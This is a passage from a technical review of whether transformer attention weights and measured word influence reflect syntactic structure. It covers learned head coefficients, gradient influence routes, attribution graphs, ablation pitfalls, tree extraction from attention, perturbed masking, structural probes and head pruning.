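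### Learning which heads to trust

Attention weights look far more useful when one stops averaging the heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measured how the probability of a model's answer changed when they deleted random parts of the preceding text. They then learned one coefficient per head to predict these changes from the attention weights:

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(s)

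Here aₕ(s) is head h's attention from the answer to part s of the text, and θₕ is that head's coefficient. Plain averaging is the special case in which all coefficients are equal.

In one of their examples, they gave the language model Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of the kicker's three field goals. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report. The coefficients matter because an average over all heads would mix the useful attention weights with many unhelpful ones.

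After learning the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues could score new texts without further deletions. The scores predicted the effects of deletion about as well as methods that make many deletions for each new text, even for models in which averaged attention was quite inaccurate.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, found the same with images. They divided each image into regions and used attention knockout in all heads and layers to hide random sets of regions from the model as it reasoned about the image. Then they trained a linear predictor on the attention weights from 2,000 examples. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured effects for two of their four models.

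| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Averaging attention across heads gave scores only slightly better than random, but combining the same weights with learned coefficients matched relevance propagation, which takes about a hundred times as long. This result is a serious problem for any method that starts by averaging heads, including standard rollout, maximum-flow scores and the diagrams in Pandey's thesis.

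This doesn't restore the simple reading of an attention graph, however, because the causal information comes from the coefficients, which are derived from measured interventions. Each head has one coefficient for all tokens, so the coefficients can correct for a head that contributes little overall, but not for a single token with an unusually short value vector. A successful prediction also doesn't establish which route the information takes, since a head might attend to a word whenever the word matters while another component delivers most of the word's content. Both studies also predict the effect of whole sentences or image regions on an answer, which is a much coarser target than the link between two words in a parse tree.

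### Flow through residual connections

Other methods look for the route directly. In 2021, Lu, Wang and colleagues, in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, used gradients to follow a word's influence from layer to layer. The influence along a path is the product of the gradients of each step,

∏ᵢ ∂πᵢ/∂πᵢ₋₁

where the πᵢ are the successive vectors on the path. They average this product over inputs that lie between a neutral word and the actual word. Since BERT has far too many paths to check them all, they search greedily. They choose the most influential vector in each layer, and then decide whether the influence between two neighbouring layers runs mainly through one of the heads or through the residual connection.

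The study tested a six-layer BERT on sentences such as "the farmers that the assistant loves … old", where the model has to fill in "is" or "are". The information that "farmers" is plural stayed at that word's position for most of the network, then passed to the gap through a single head in the last layer. Across all the study's tasks, residual connections made up 75.4% of the steps between layers, and a graph of attention weights alone would miss them. Standard attention rollout includes residual connections but always gives them the same share.

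To test the routes, Lu and colleagues kept only the vectors on them and set all others to zero. Accuracy on the "farmers" sentences stayed at 96%, the same as for the complete model. Accuracy was 61% when they chose the routes by multiplying attention weights instead, and 55% with random routes, while guessing would give 50%. In a stricter test, they also removed all heads and residual connections that were not on the routes, and accuracy dropped to 70%. It fell to 50% when they replaced each residual connection on the routes with all eight heads, so the heads could not substitute for the residual connections.

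The retained routes are those that push the model towards the correct answer, so the test removes the influences that push it towards the wrong one. In sentences where a pronoun such as "himself" must match a noun in gender, the reduced model scored 99% and the complete model 73%. The reduced model's high accuracy shows that the routes carry enough information for the right answer, but not that the complete model relies on them to the same degree.

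Attention weights did help to identify the right head. On the grammatical tasks, when a route between two tokens ran through a head, that head had the largest weight for the pair in 46 to 59% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. The head with the largest weight is a reasonable first guess for which head moves information between two words, but a large weight doesn't show whether information moves between them at all in that layer.

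Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes also include the residual connection, and require much less computation than gradients along many paths. But they take the attention weights as given, so they can't show why a head attended to a word.

### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Attribution graphs, the diagrams of features that circuit-tracer draws, have the same gap for a different reason. To build one, researchers replace the feed-forward networks with the auxiliary networks that learned the features. They run the model on a prompt and freeze the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the on-off state of every unit. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, freezing these makes the model linear around that prompt, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

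The edge from one feature to another is

f · J · g

where f is the direction that the first feature adds to the model's internal state, g is the direction to which the second feature responds, and J describes how the frozen network passes changes between them. For a route through one attention head, this equals the attention weight multiplied by how strongly the head's value and output matrices connect f to g. Like Ferrando and Voita's contributions, the edge therefore takes account of what the head extracts from a word.

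The complete graph is usually too large to read. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output, then the edges that account for 95% of the remaining edge effects. Small effects can add up, so a missing edge in a pruned graph doesn't mean there is no connection.

Freezing attention also means that an edge leaves out part of an intervention's effect. If an experimenter changed a feature, later queries and keys would change too, and heads might attend to different positions. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, calls explaining the attention weights a separate, harder problem and leaves it to future work.

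Researchers have tried to close this gap in several ways. If a query and a key are both sums of features, the attention score splits into one term for each pair of features:

q · k = Σₘ Σₙ qₘ · kₙ

where qₘ is the part of the query that comes from feature m and kₙ is the part of the key that comes from feature n. A large term suggests why the head attended from one word to the other. Kamath and colleagues explain attention patterns through feature interactions of this kind and add the results to attribution graphs. For the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia can now draw graphs in which attention has its own nodes, and list the pairs of features that contribute most to each node's attention. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research site, describes another approach, in which every feature learns its own combination of the heads' attention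 patterns. This suits features that the model spreads over several heads.

One can also train the model so that attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained further to use few attention links. Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens within heads, to account for 90% of each edge. In one case five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. An edge that runs through forty heads has no single attention weight to compare with a grammatical link. But findings from the sparse model may not hold for the original, because the extra training may have changed how the model does the task.

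### Unusual states and compensation

Interventions can also mislead, most commonly by putting the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a head adds the same vector to every token, whatever the sentence. Later layers were trained with this vector present, so setting the head's output to zero could disrupt the model badly, even though the head carries no information about the words. Mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average, would leave the model's output unchanged. The two methods would then lead to opposite conclusions about the head, and mean ablation is the better choice for studying syntax.

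Activation patching reduces this problem by using vectors from real runs, but doesn't remove it. If we copy the vector for a singular "key" into a sentence about "keys", the vectors for the surrounding words may still contain traces of the plural. The model then processes a combination of vectors that no actual sentence would produce. The result also depends on the pair of sentences. Patching between "key" and "keys" can show where the model represents number, but not how it identifies the subject if both words are subjects in the same position.

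Conversely, an intervention can have too little effect because another component compensates. Suppose two heads each output a signal of strength 1 when the subject is singular, and a later unit passes on their sum up to a maximum of 1. Removing either head alone leaves that unit's output unchanged.

| Heads removed | Sum of the reports | Output of the later unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 |
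| Both | 0 | 0 |

If two heads do the same job, removing just one has no effect, so testing heads one at a time would make both look useless. Kadem and Zheng point out that in such cases importance belongs to the combination, not to any one component. Later layers may also adjust when an earlier head is removed, for example by attending to another word that carries the same information. Reusing the recorded attention weights prevents later heads from changing where they attend, but the feed-forward networks can still adjust.

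The number of runs grows quickly when researchers test combinations of heads. BERT-base has 144 heads but 10,296 pairs, and each pair may need a run for every sentence in the test set. Most experiments therefore remove heads one at a time, or in groups that the researchers choose in advance. If removing a single head that links verbs to their objects barely changes the model's output, we can't conclude that the model doesn't use the link, because another head may supply it.

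## Comparisons of attention and word influence with annotated parse trees

Researchers must find an attention head that links verbs to their objects before they can remove it. To do so, they run a model on sentences from a treebank and check which words each head connects. Perturbed Masking, a related method, measures the effect of one word on another instead of using attention weights, so it tests whether the causal structure itself resembles a parse tree.

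### Extracting a tree from a matrix

Models split some words into several tokens, but treebanks annotate whole words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) therefore sums the attention weights to a word's tokens and averages the weights from them, so each word's weights still sum to 1. Most studies also leave out the marker tokens. This is sensible when comparing attention with grammar, but it discards the weights that lead into a sentence embedding taken from the start marker.

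Suppose one head produces the following weights for "dogs chase big cats". Each row shows how one word divides its attention.

| | dogs | chase | big | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| chase | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| big | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| cats | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The simplest method takes the word to which each word is most strongly linked as its governor. This correctly makes "chase" the governor of "dogs" and "cats" the governor of "big". It wrongly makes "big" the governor of "cats", which should be "chase", and assigns "cats" as the governor of "chase", which is the root and has none. If the root counts as an attachment, the UAS is 2/4, or 50%. If direction is ignored, the four assignments give three different links, which match the three in the parse tree, so the UUAS is 100%. The link between "chase" and "cats" is recovered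 because the verb attends most strongly to its object, even though the object attends most strongly to "big".

In longer sentences, the strongest links often fail to connect all the words. A maximum spanning tree algorithm avoids this by finding the tree with the highest total weight. If we again read each weight as pointing from a word to its governor, that tree has "cats" as its root and a total weight of 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.70. Its UAS is still 50%. Many studies give the algorithm the true root, which here is "chase". The highest-weight tree is then the correct one, with a total of 1.65.

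If we assume instead that governors attend to their dependents, the best tree with "chase" as the root attaches "big" to the verb and "cats" to "big". Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, avoid choosing a direction by multiplying the two attention weights between each pair of words. The products are 0.18 for dogs–chase, 0.14 for chase–cats and 0.315 for big–cats, higher than for any other pair, so the tree is correct again.

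| Method | UAS | UUAS |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest link | 50% | 100% |
| Spanning tree, root unknown | 50% | 100% |
| Spanning tree, root given | 100% | 100% |
| Spanning tree, root given, governors attend to dependents | 50% | 67% |

To get a constituency tree, one can split the sentence into two parts, then split each part again until only single words remain. It is natural to cut where the words within each part attend strongly to each other and weakly to the words in the other part. If we cut after "chase", the average attention weight is 0.51 within the parts and 0.19 between them, a bigger difference than for either of the other cuts. The resulting tree is ((dogs chase) (big cats)), but the treebank has (dogs (chase (big cats))). Two of the three phrases match, so F1 is 0.67. The rule that always splits off the first word ignores attention and scores 1, so it does better on phrases than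 the matrix that produced a perfect dependency tree.

### Heads that follow one grammatical relation

Clark and colleagues applied the strongest-link method to BERT-base on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank. For each grammatical relation, they compared the best of the 144 heads with the best fixed-position rule, such as "the governor is the next word". Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, did much the same with BERT-large, which has 384 heads, on 1,000 English sentences from a Universal Dependencies treebank. They ignored the direction of links. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

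| Relation | Best head, Clark | Fixed position, Clark | Best head, Htut | Fixed position, Htut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Auxiliary verb | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverbial modifier | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

The results for objects and determiners are the best evidence for syntactic heads. An English object can be one, two or more words after its verb, so a rule that always picks the same position is right no more than about 40% of the time, while a single head is right in over 86% of cases. The adjective result of 84% is much weaker evidence, because adjectives usually come right before their noun and a positional rule is right 78.7% of the time. For nouns that modify other nouns, Clark and colleagues' best head beat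 the positional rule by only 0.2 points, with 70.4% against 70.2%.

These patterns come from training. In a BERT-large with random weights, the best head found 16.8% of subjects, 12.9% of objects and 11.1% of adjectives.

These heads are specialized. In the head that Clark and colleagues found for objects, objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator marker at the end of the text. Clark and colleagues interpret the attention to the marker as surplus weight, much as Vig did with attention to the first token in GPT-2. They support this with the finding that, from layer five onwards, small changes in the attention to the marker hardly affected BERT's predictions. If they are right, the weights that such a head gives to the remaining words are mostly left over too. An extraction method that removes the marker and then assigns a governor to every word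 would turn these leftover weights into links.

Clark and colleagues got the highest accuracy when the dependent attended to its governor, for every relation in their main results except the objects of prepositions. Information then passes from the governor to the dependent, the opposite of Pandey's second prediction. This is some evidence against the prediction, but the method favours that direction because a word's strongest link can identify only one other word. That is enough to find a dependent's only governor, but not all the dependents of a verb that has several. Adding up the contributions in each direction would be a fairer test.

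Further training on another task can change which relations the heads follow. Htut and colleagues tested a BERT-large that had also learned to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. Its best head for clauses that act as adverbs, such as "because I forgot", reached 34.5% accuracy, up from 26.6% before the extra training. For clauses that act as subjects, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 63.0%, but every percentage reported for that relation matches a whole number of cases out of 27, so the increase is probably only four more correct links.

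### Whole dependency trees

Some heads specialise in particular relations, but no single head parses whole sentences well. Clark and colleagues' best head reached a UAS of 34.5% across all relations, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that always chooses the next word.

In 2018, Raganato and Tiedemann tried to extract whole trees from the encoders of transformer translation models. They computed a maximum spanning tree for each attention head separately, starting from the annotated root. In later papers, Htut and colleagues say that the best score was not significantly higher than that of a right-branching tree, in which every word attaches to its neighbour, but Ravishankar and colleagues say that it beat several strong baselines. Both papers agree that no head came close to matching a real parser.

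Htut and colleagues used the same method on BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more text. In most layers, the best trees scored slightly higher than right-branching ones. This small lead is doubtful because the spanning trees started from the correct root and the right-branching trees did not. RoBERTa ranked last among the trained models with the strongest-link method but first with spanning trees, so ranking models by syntactic attention may only reflect the extraction method.

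In 2019, Vig and Belinkov measured dependency alignment in GPT-2, the share of attention that falls on grammatical links. It was highest in the middle layers, while attention in the deepest layers connected the most distant words. This measure avoids the problems of extracting trees from attention, but it also rises when a head attends to nearby words, because many grammatical links are short.

Ravishankar and colleagues tested a multilingual version of BERT on the same 1,000 sentences in 18 languages. Testing several languages is useful because English word order is so regular that position and grammar are hard to tell apart. The table shows the UUAS of the best of 144 heads for some of the languages, next to a baseline that links every pair of neighbouring words.

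| Language | Best head | Neighbours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 53 | 40 | 13 |
| German | 49 | 36 | 13 |
| English | 47 | 36 | 11 |
| Spanish | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Korean | 64 | 55 | 9 |
| Hindi | 48 | 46 | 2 |
| French | 41 | 40 | 1 |
| Italian | 41 | 40 | 1 |
| Chinese | 42 | 41 | 1 |

The best head beat the baseline in all 18 languages, though only narrowly in some. Ravishankar and colleagues suspect that splitting Chinese text into single characters distorts its result, but they have no explanation for French and Italian. Grammar is an unlikely cause, since Spanish is closely related to both and has the same baseline, yet its best head scored nine points higher.

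The study's strongest result is for the subject relation. Guessing that the subject is always at the same distance from the verb finds at most 39% of subjects in English and only 10% in Hindi, where the object and its modifiers usually stand between the subject and the verb. A single attention head, the ninth in layer three, finds 60% of subjects in English and 52% in Hindi, which it could not do merely by preferring a certain distance.

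### Phrases

Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, looked for phrases in the encoders of six translation models covering every pairing of English, German and French. In about two thirds of the heads, they saw runs of neighbouring tokens that all attended to the same token. These runs appear on a heat map as vertical bars, which together resemble a balustrade. Many runs coincided with phrases, such as a noun with its article, and runs from different heads could be nested in one another.

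The algorithm treats each run as a possible phrase. It scores the run by its average attention weight, adds the scores from all 96 heads, and rescales them so that it doesn't favor short phrases just because they are more common. It then searches for the binary tree with the highest total score. A phrase counts as correct if it doesn't partly overlap with any phrase in the reference parse. For English, F1 was 32.8% with the English-to-German encoder and 26.8% with the best baseline. Across all six models, the gains were between 6 and 13 points.

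These gains look clearer than those for dependency trees, but the baselines were weak. The strongest was a balanced binary tree that leans to the right. The comparison did not include a fully right-branching tree, which might well have scored higher, since Mareček and Rosa point out that the English reference trees are strongly right-branching. The reference trees also came from an automatic parser rather than from annotators.

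Mareček and Rosa then selected the heads that gave the best trees on 100 sentences and tested them on all 1,000. F1 rose by another 3 to 10 points, though they warn that the selection probably inflates these figures. About a third of the selected heads were in the first layer, where most heads attend to the same token, its neighbours or very short runs. Simple grouping of adjacent words may therefore have contributed much to the trees.

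Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, started from the idea that neighbouring words in the same phrase should attend to similar words. Luo measured the distance dᵢ between the attention rows of each word and the next, and split the sentence where the distance was greatest. The best head in BERT-base reached an F1 of 39.47 on the Penn Treebank test set, compared with 39.46 for a baseline of fully right-branching trees.

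The near tie may come from the method, which adds a preference for right-branching trees to every distance:

d̂ᵢ = dᵢ + 1.5 · mean(d) · (1 − (i−1)/(m−1))

where m is the number of gaps between words. The bonus is one and a half times the average distance at the first gap and falls steadily to zero at the last. Suppose a head contains no information about phrases, and all its distances are equal. The adjusted distances then decrease from left to right, the algorithm always splits off the first word, and the result is exactly the right-branching tree. A head with no grammatical information can therefore score 39.46.

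The best heads did better on individual types of phrase, recovering 46.5% of noun phrases and 57.3% of prepositional phrases, compared with 24.9% and 42.4% for right-branching trees. But each figure comes from the head that scored best on that type, and it measures only recall, so it doesn't penalize a head for proposing many wrong phrases.

Luo also trained the models further on several tasks. Training on sentence similarity, a common way to produce sentence embeddings, lowered the average phrase score of the upper layers, while training on logical inference between sentences raised it. In RoBERTa, training to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question raised the best head's score from 39.60 to 43.95. These mixed results do not support the idea that attention becomes more like a constituency tree when a model must compare the meanings of whole sentences.

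### Measuring influence by masking words

Attention weights might match parse trees poorly because they are a poor measure of the influence between words. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured this influence directly and compared it with treebanks.

To find the influence of "big" on "cats" in "dogs chase big cats", they first hide "cats" and record the vector that BERT computes for the gap in "dogs chase big ___". Then they hide "big" as well and record the vector for the same gap in "dogs chase ___ ___". The influence is the distance between the two vectors:

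f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ‖H(x∖{xᵢ})ᵢ − H(x∖{xᵢ, xⱼ})ᵢ‖

where x∖{xᵢ} is the sentence without word i, and H(·)ᵢ is the final vector at that word's position. Word i stays hidden throughout because its own content would otherwise dominate the vector. BERT learned from sentences with hidden words, so this intervention puts it in a less unusual state than most ablations would. A ten-word sentence requires 55 different inputs, ten with one gap and 45 with two.

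The result is a matrix of influences between all pairs of words, from which Wu and colleagues extracted trees in the usual ways. They tested BERT-base on the same English treebank as Htut and colleagues, and gave both their method and the baseline the correct root.

| Measure | Measured influence | Chain of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| UAS | 41.7% | 35.0% |
| UUAS | 52.1% | 39.9% |

A BERT with random weights had a UAS of only 10.2%, so training does add grammatical information to the matrix. But the trained model's lead over the chain is modest, and it depends on the tree-building algorithm and the measure of influence. The best score came from an algorithm that forbids crossing links, which suits English because its links rarely cross. With the ordinary spanning tree algorithm, the UAS fell to 33.2%, slightly below the chain. It also fell below the chain, to 34.1%, when Wu and colleagues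 measured influence by the change in the probability of the correct word instead of the change in the vector. On a set of sentences of up to ten words, every version beat the chain, and the best one scored 58.6% against the chain's 49.5%.

A change in a vector shows that one word affects another's representation, but some of that change may not affect the model's prediction. When Wu and colleagues measured only the effect on the probability of the correct prediction, their results matched the grammar of ordinary sentences no better than a rule that links neighbouring words.

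The results for phrases were similar. Wu and colleagues split each sentence into parts so that influence was strong within the parts and weak between them. The resulting trees had an F1 of 42.1% on the Penn Treebank test set, compared with 39.8% for right-branching trees. The table breaks this down by type of phrase and adds the best attention heads from Luo's study, which used the same test set. The figures for single types are recall.

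| Phrase | Measured influence | Best attention head | Right-branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 44.6% | 46.5% | 25.0% |
| Prepositional phrase | 50.6% | 57.3% | 42.4% |
| Verb phrase | 47.0% | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Subordinate clause | 51.9% | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| All phrases (F1) | 42.1% | 39.5% | 39.8% |

Measured influence identifies noun phrases and prepositional phrases much better than the right-branching rule does, but it is worse at verb phrases and clauses. English verb phrases usually run to the end of their clause, so the rule, which groups everything to the right, does well on them. The attention heads look better on individual types because Luo could choose a different head for each one, while Wu and colleagues had to use the same tree for all types.

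Measured influence and attention beat their baselines by similar margins when compared with parse trees. On the same English sentences, measured influence beats the chain baseline by 12 points of UUAS, and the best head of multilingual BERT beats its neighbour baseline by 11. The comparison is rough because the models and baselines differ slightly, but there is no sign of a large gap. At least in BERT, the effects between words follow parse trees only loosely, so there is little reason to think that the attention weights obscure a causal structure that closely matches syntax.

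Perturbed Masking can find influence between words that a parse tree does not link. In "the doctor treated the patient", "doctor" helps to predict "patient", although the parse tree links each noun to the verb and not to the other noun. Perturbed Masking measures the total effect of one word on another, which includes such associations of meaning as well as influence that passes through other words. A parse tree of n words has only n − 1 links, so it leaves out every other dependency that a model might use to predict a missing word.

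Some mismatches may also arise because the model has learned a different grammar, rather than none. Wu and colleagues gave their extracted trees to a sentiment classifier, and the trees helped it at least as much as those from a standard parser. This suggests that the extracted trees capture useful groupings of words, though those groupings may not be syntactic.

### Newer results from decoders

A decoder's mask leaves only one attention weight for each pair of words, so *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* takes each word's strongest link in either direction as the prediction. The paper covers GPT-2 models and the Pythia decoders with 70 to 410 million parameters. Weights from later words tend to be smaller because those words divide their attention among more tokens, but correcting for this made little difference.

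The study picks the best head for each grammatical relation and averages their accuracies, giving common relations more weight. In all these decoders with at least two layers, the score rises suddenly early in training, which is good evidence that specialised heads form in decoders too. The study calls this score UAS, but it doesn't measure a parser's accuracy, because choosing which head to consult for a word requires already knowing the word's grammatical relation, and the heads are chosen and scored on the same links. The score therefore can't be compared with the UAS of a single tree.

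Much of the newer evidence on larger decoders comes from structural probes, which recover the parse tree from word vectors rather than attention weights. Vigneaux and colleagues trained separate probes on the vectors from many successive points in each of their five models. The table gives each model's best probe score on Penn Treebank sentences outside the training set.

| Model | Type | Best UUAS |
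|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 81.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | encoder | 78.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | decoder | 78.3% |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 77.6% |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 76.2% |

GPT-J has roughly fifty times as many parameters as BERT-base but scores three points lower, so size alone doesn't make dependency trees easier to recover. A RoBERTa model trained only on sentences with shuffled words scored just 9.3%. A trained probe therefore can't reconstruct the trees from just any set of word vectors, and its results depend on the model having been trained on ordered text.

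Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, examined where such probes fail in two decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and in BERT-large. The probes did far better than a rule based on word distance, but they were also biased towards words close together. In simple sentences where only adverbs separated the subject from the verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject link by about 40 percentage points. Word predictability made little difference.

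In sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, which produced a wrong tree. This happened more often when the nouns were both singular or both plural. The transformers tested by Abnar and Zuidema and by Lu and colleagues chose the right verb form in 96% of sentences with an intervening noun. Those were different models, but the contrast suggests that a probe can miss a link that a model uses.

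Depth in the tree also lowered accuracy, though distance mattered more. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the most deeply embedded subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are also the closest together of the three pairs. The probes were most accurate on pairs of this kind. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that the training treebank contains mostly links between neighbours, so part of the bias may come from the probe rather than the model.

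Vigneaux and colleagues asked what makes some grammatical relations easier to recover than others. Across 42 relations, three properties of a relation predicted 61 to 75% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model. Two of these properties are the average and the spread of the log of the number of words between governor and dependent. In BERT-base, doubling the typical distance between the two words lowered the predicted accuracy by about 17 points.

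The third property is the diversity of a relation's governors, which means grammatical heads and not attention heads. Vigneaux and colleagues measure it with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x,y) p(y)

where p(x) is the share of a relation's links in which word x is the governor, and Z(x,y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. Suppose a relation has only two governors, each in half the cases. If the words are completely dissimilar, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, H is −log₂(0.5 + 0.4), or 0.15 bits. In BERT-base, each additional bit lowered the predicted accuracy by about 8 points.

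The effect of diversity suggests that the models' representations of relations such as "object of" are partly tied to particular groups of words, since a fully abstract representation would work equally well for any verb. Vigneaux and colleagues connect this effect with Clark and colleagues' finding that dependents tend to attend to their governors. A head may be less able to direct attention to governors whose vectors point in many different directions, but this is a conjecture, since Vigneaux and colleagues did not measure attention.

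However, a preference for nearby words doesn't explain all of the probe's accuracy. For clauses that complete a verb, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", its accuracy on BERT-base hardly fell as the distance between the linked words grew, and these links cover a wide range of distances.

All these decoders are years older and much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The similarity between GPT-2 and GPT-J gives some reason to expect the same pattern in larger models. But a sixfold or thousandfold increase in scale, with different training, could change which heads specialise and how far apart linked words can be.

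### How selection, roots and conventions affect the scores

Picking the best of many heads raises the score even if none of them follows grammar. Suppose 144 heads each have a true accuracy of 40%, and their errors are independent. The best head would score about 53% on 100 examples by luck, and about 44% on 1,000. Luck of this size can't explain a result like 86% against 40% for objects, but it could explain a lead of a few points, especially for rare relations. Choosing heads on one set of sentences and testing them on another would remove the problem.

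In Ravishankar and colleagues' study of 18 languages, the eighth head in layer ten gave the best trees for seven of them. This would be very unlikely if the best head for each language were determined by chance, but the sentences are translations of one another, so the languages aren't fully independent tests.

Knowing the correct root helps most when the score depends on the direction of dependencies, as in the worked example, where it raised the UAS from 50% to 100%. Wu and colleagues kept the comparison fair by giving the root to the baseline as well. The choice of baseline matters just as much. A right-branching tree is a strong baseline for English, and a method that beats only random or balanced trees may have found just that English phrases tend to branch to the right.

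Annotation conventions can turn a reasonable link into an error. For "on Sunday", Wu and colleagues' method made "on" the governor, as some treebanks do, but in Universal Dependencies the governor is "Sunday". Clark and colleagues found an attention head that linked the possessive ending "'s" to the noun that follows it, while their treebank links the possessor to that noun. They counted the attention head's link as correct, and its 80.5% accuracy on possessives depends on that decision. Ignoring the direction of links solves only part of the problem. In "It closed on Sunday", both conventions link "on" and "Sunday", but "closed" is linked to "on" in a treebank that makes "on" the governor and to "Sunday" in Universal Dependencies. Wu and colleagues also report neutral edge direction, a score meant to be less sensitive to such choices, on which their method reached 69.6% and the chain of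 neighbours 41.2%.

The largest gap in scores in this research is between attention weights and hidden states. Structural probes of hidden states reach a UUAS of about 80%, while the best single heads and measured influence reach about 50% on English. Training explains part of the difference. Each of Vigneaux and colleagues' probes for BERT-base has 49,152 parameters, fitted to about 800,000 annotated links, whereas a spanning tree from a single head uses annotated links only to choose the head and sometimes the root.

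Clark and colleagues trained a combination of all 144 heads, with coefficients that depended on the two words being compared, and reached a UAS of 77%. The same procedure did much worse on a BERT whose weights were random except in its word and position vectors. So attention weights contain a good deal of syntax, but it is spread over many heads, and combining it requires annotated trees.

Hidden states can also contain syntax that doesn't appear in the attention weights. A feed-forward network might combine a word's content with its context to mark it as a subject, and the residual connection would carry that mark to later layers without any visible attention link to the verb. A probe could then recover the link between subject and verb from their two vectors. Vigneaux and colleagues caution that nobody has yet proved that the models use the structure these probes detect.

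## Experiments that remove, suppress or impose syntactic attention

One of BERT's heads links about 86% of objects to their verbs, but BERT's predictions may not depend on that head. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) borrow two terms from biology for heads that match the grammar without being needed. A spandrel is a side effect of training that never contributed anything, while a vestigial head was needed early in training but no longer is. Either kind could score well against a treebank. To test whether syntactic heads matter, researchers have removed heads from trained models, discouraged models from forming syntactic heads, and built models whose attention must follow a parse tree.

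### Removing heads from trained models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested how many heads a translation model can work without, and which ones remain. Their models translate from English and have encoders with six layers of eight heads each. They call a head positional if its strongest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. They call it syntactic if it finds a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than the best fixed position does. In a model trained on film subtitles, one head linked objects to their verbs with 84% accuracy, compared with 46% for the best fixed position.

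They then multiplied the output of each head by a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

L = L(translation) + λ Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

A larger λ closes more gates. Almost every gate ended up either fully open or fully closed, so the result was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. With 4 of its 48 encoder heads remaining, the subtitle model lost only 0.25 points of BLEU (a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation). On a harder dataset, 10 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 points of the full model.

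With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every function that Voita and colleagues had identified, including the syntactic ones. This suggests that syntactic heads are useful for translation, but the evidence is indirect. The remaining heads kept learning as others were removed, and some positional heads began to follow grammatical relations, so a function could survive without its original head. BLEU also measures the whole translation, and a model could lose some grammatical information while still choosing most of the right words.

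Models trained from scratch with the reduced number of heads did worse than models pruned to that number. For the most heavily pruned model on the harder dataset, in which Voita and colleagues also removed decoder heads, the scores were 28.4 from scratch and 28.9 after pruning. A model may therefore need more heads during training than afterwards.

A more recent experiment found a smaller role for attention. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, studied transformations such as turning "The teacher graded the exams" into "The exams were graded by the teacher". In Llama 3 8B, a decoder with 32 layers, they set the output of each head and each feed-forward network to zero in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct token fell. Feed-forward networks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention heads for 35%.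 Several heads contributed to each transformation, but none was a bottleneck. Layers 24 and above accounted for 38% of the effect, although they make up a little over a quarter of the network.

The model still needs attention despite this split, because a feed-forward network can only use information from other words after attention has moved it there. The comparison is also between single heads and whole feed-forward networks, which lowers attention's share of the total when heads can substitute for one another.

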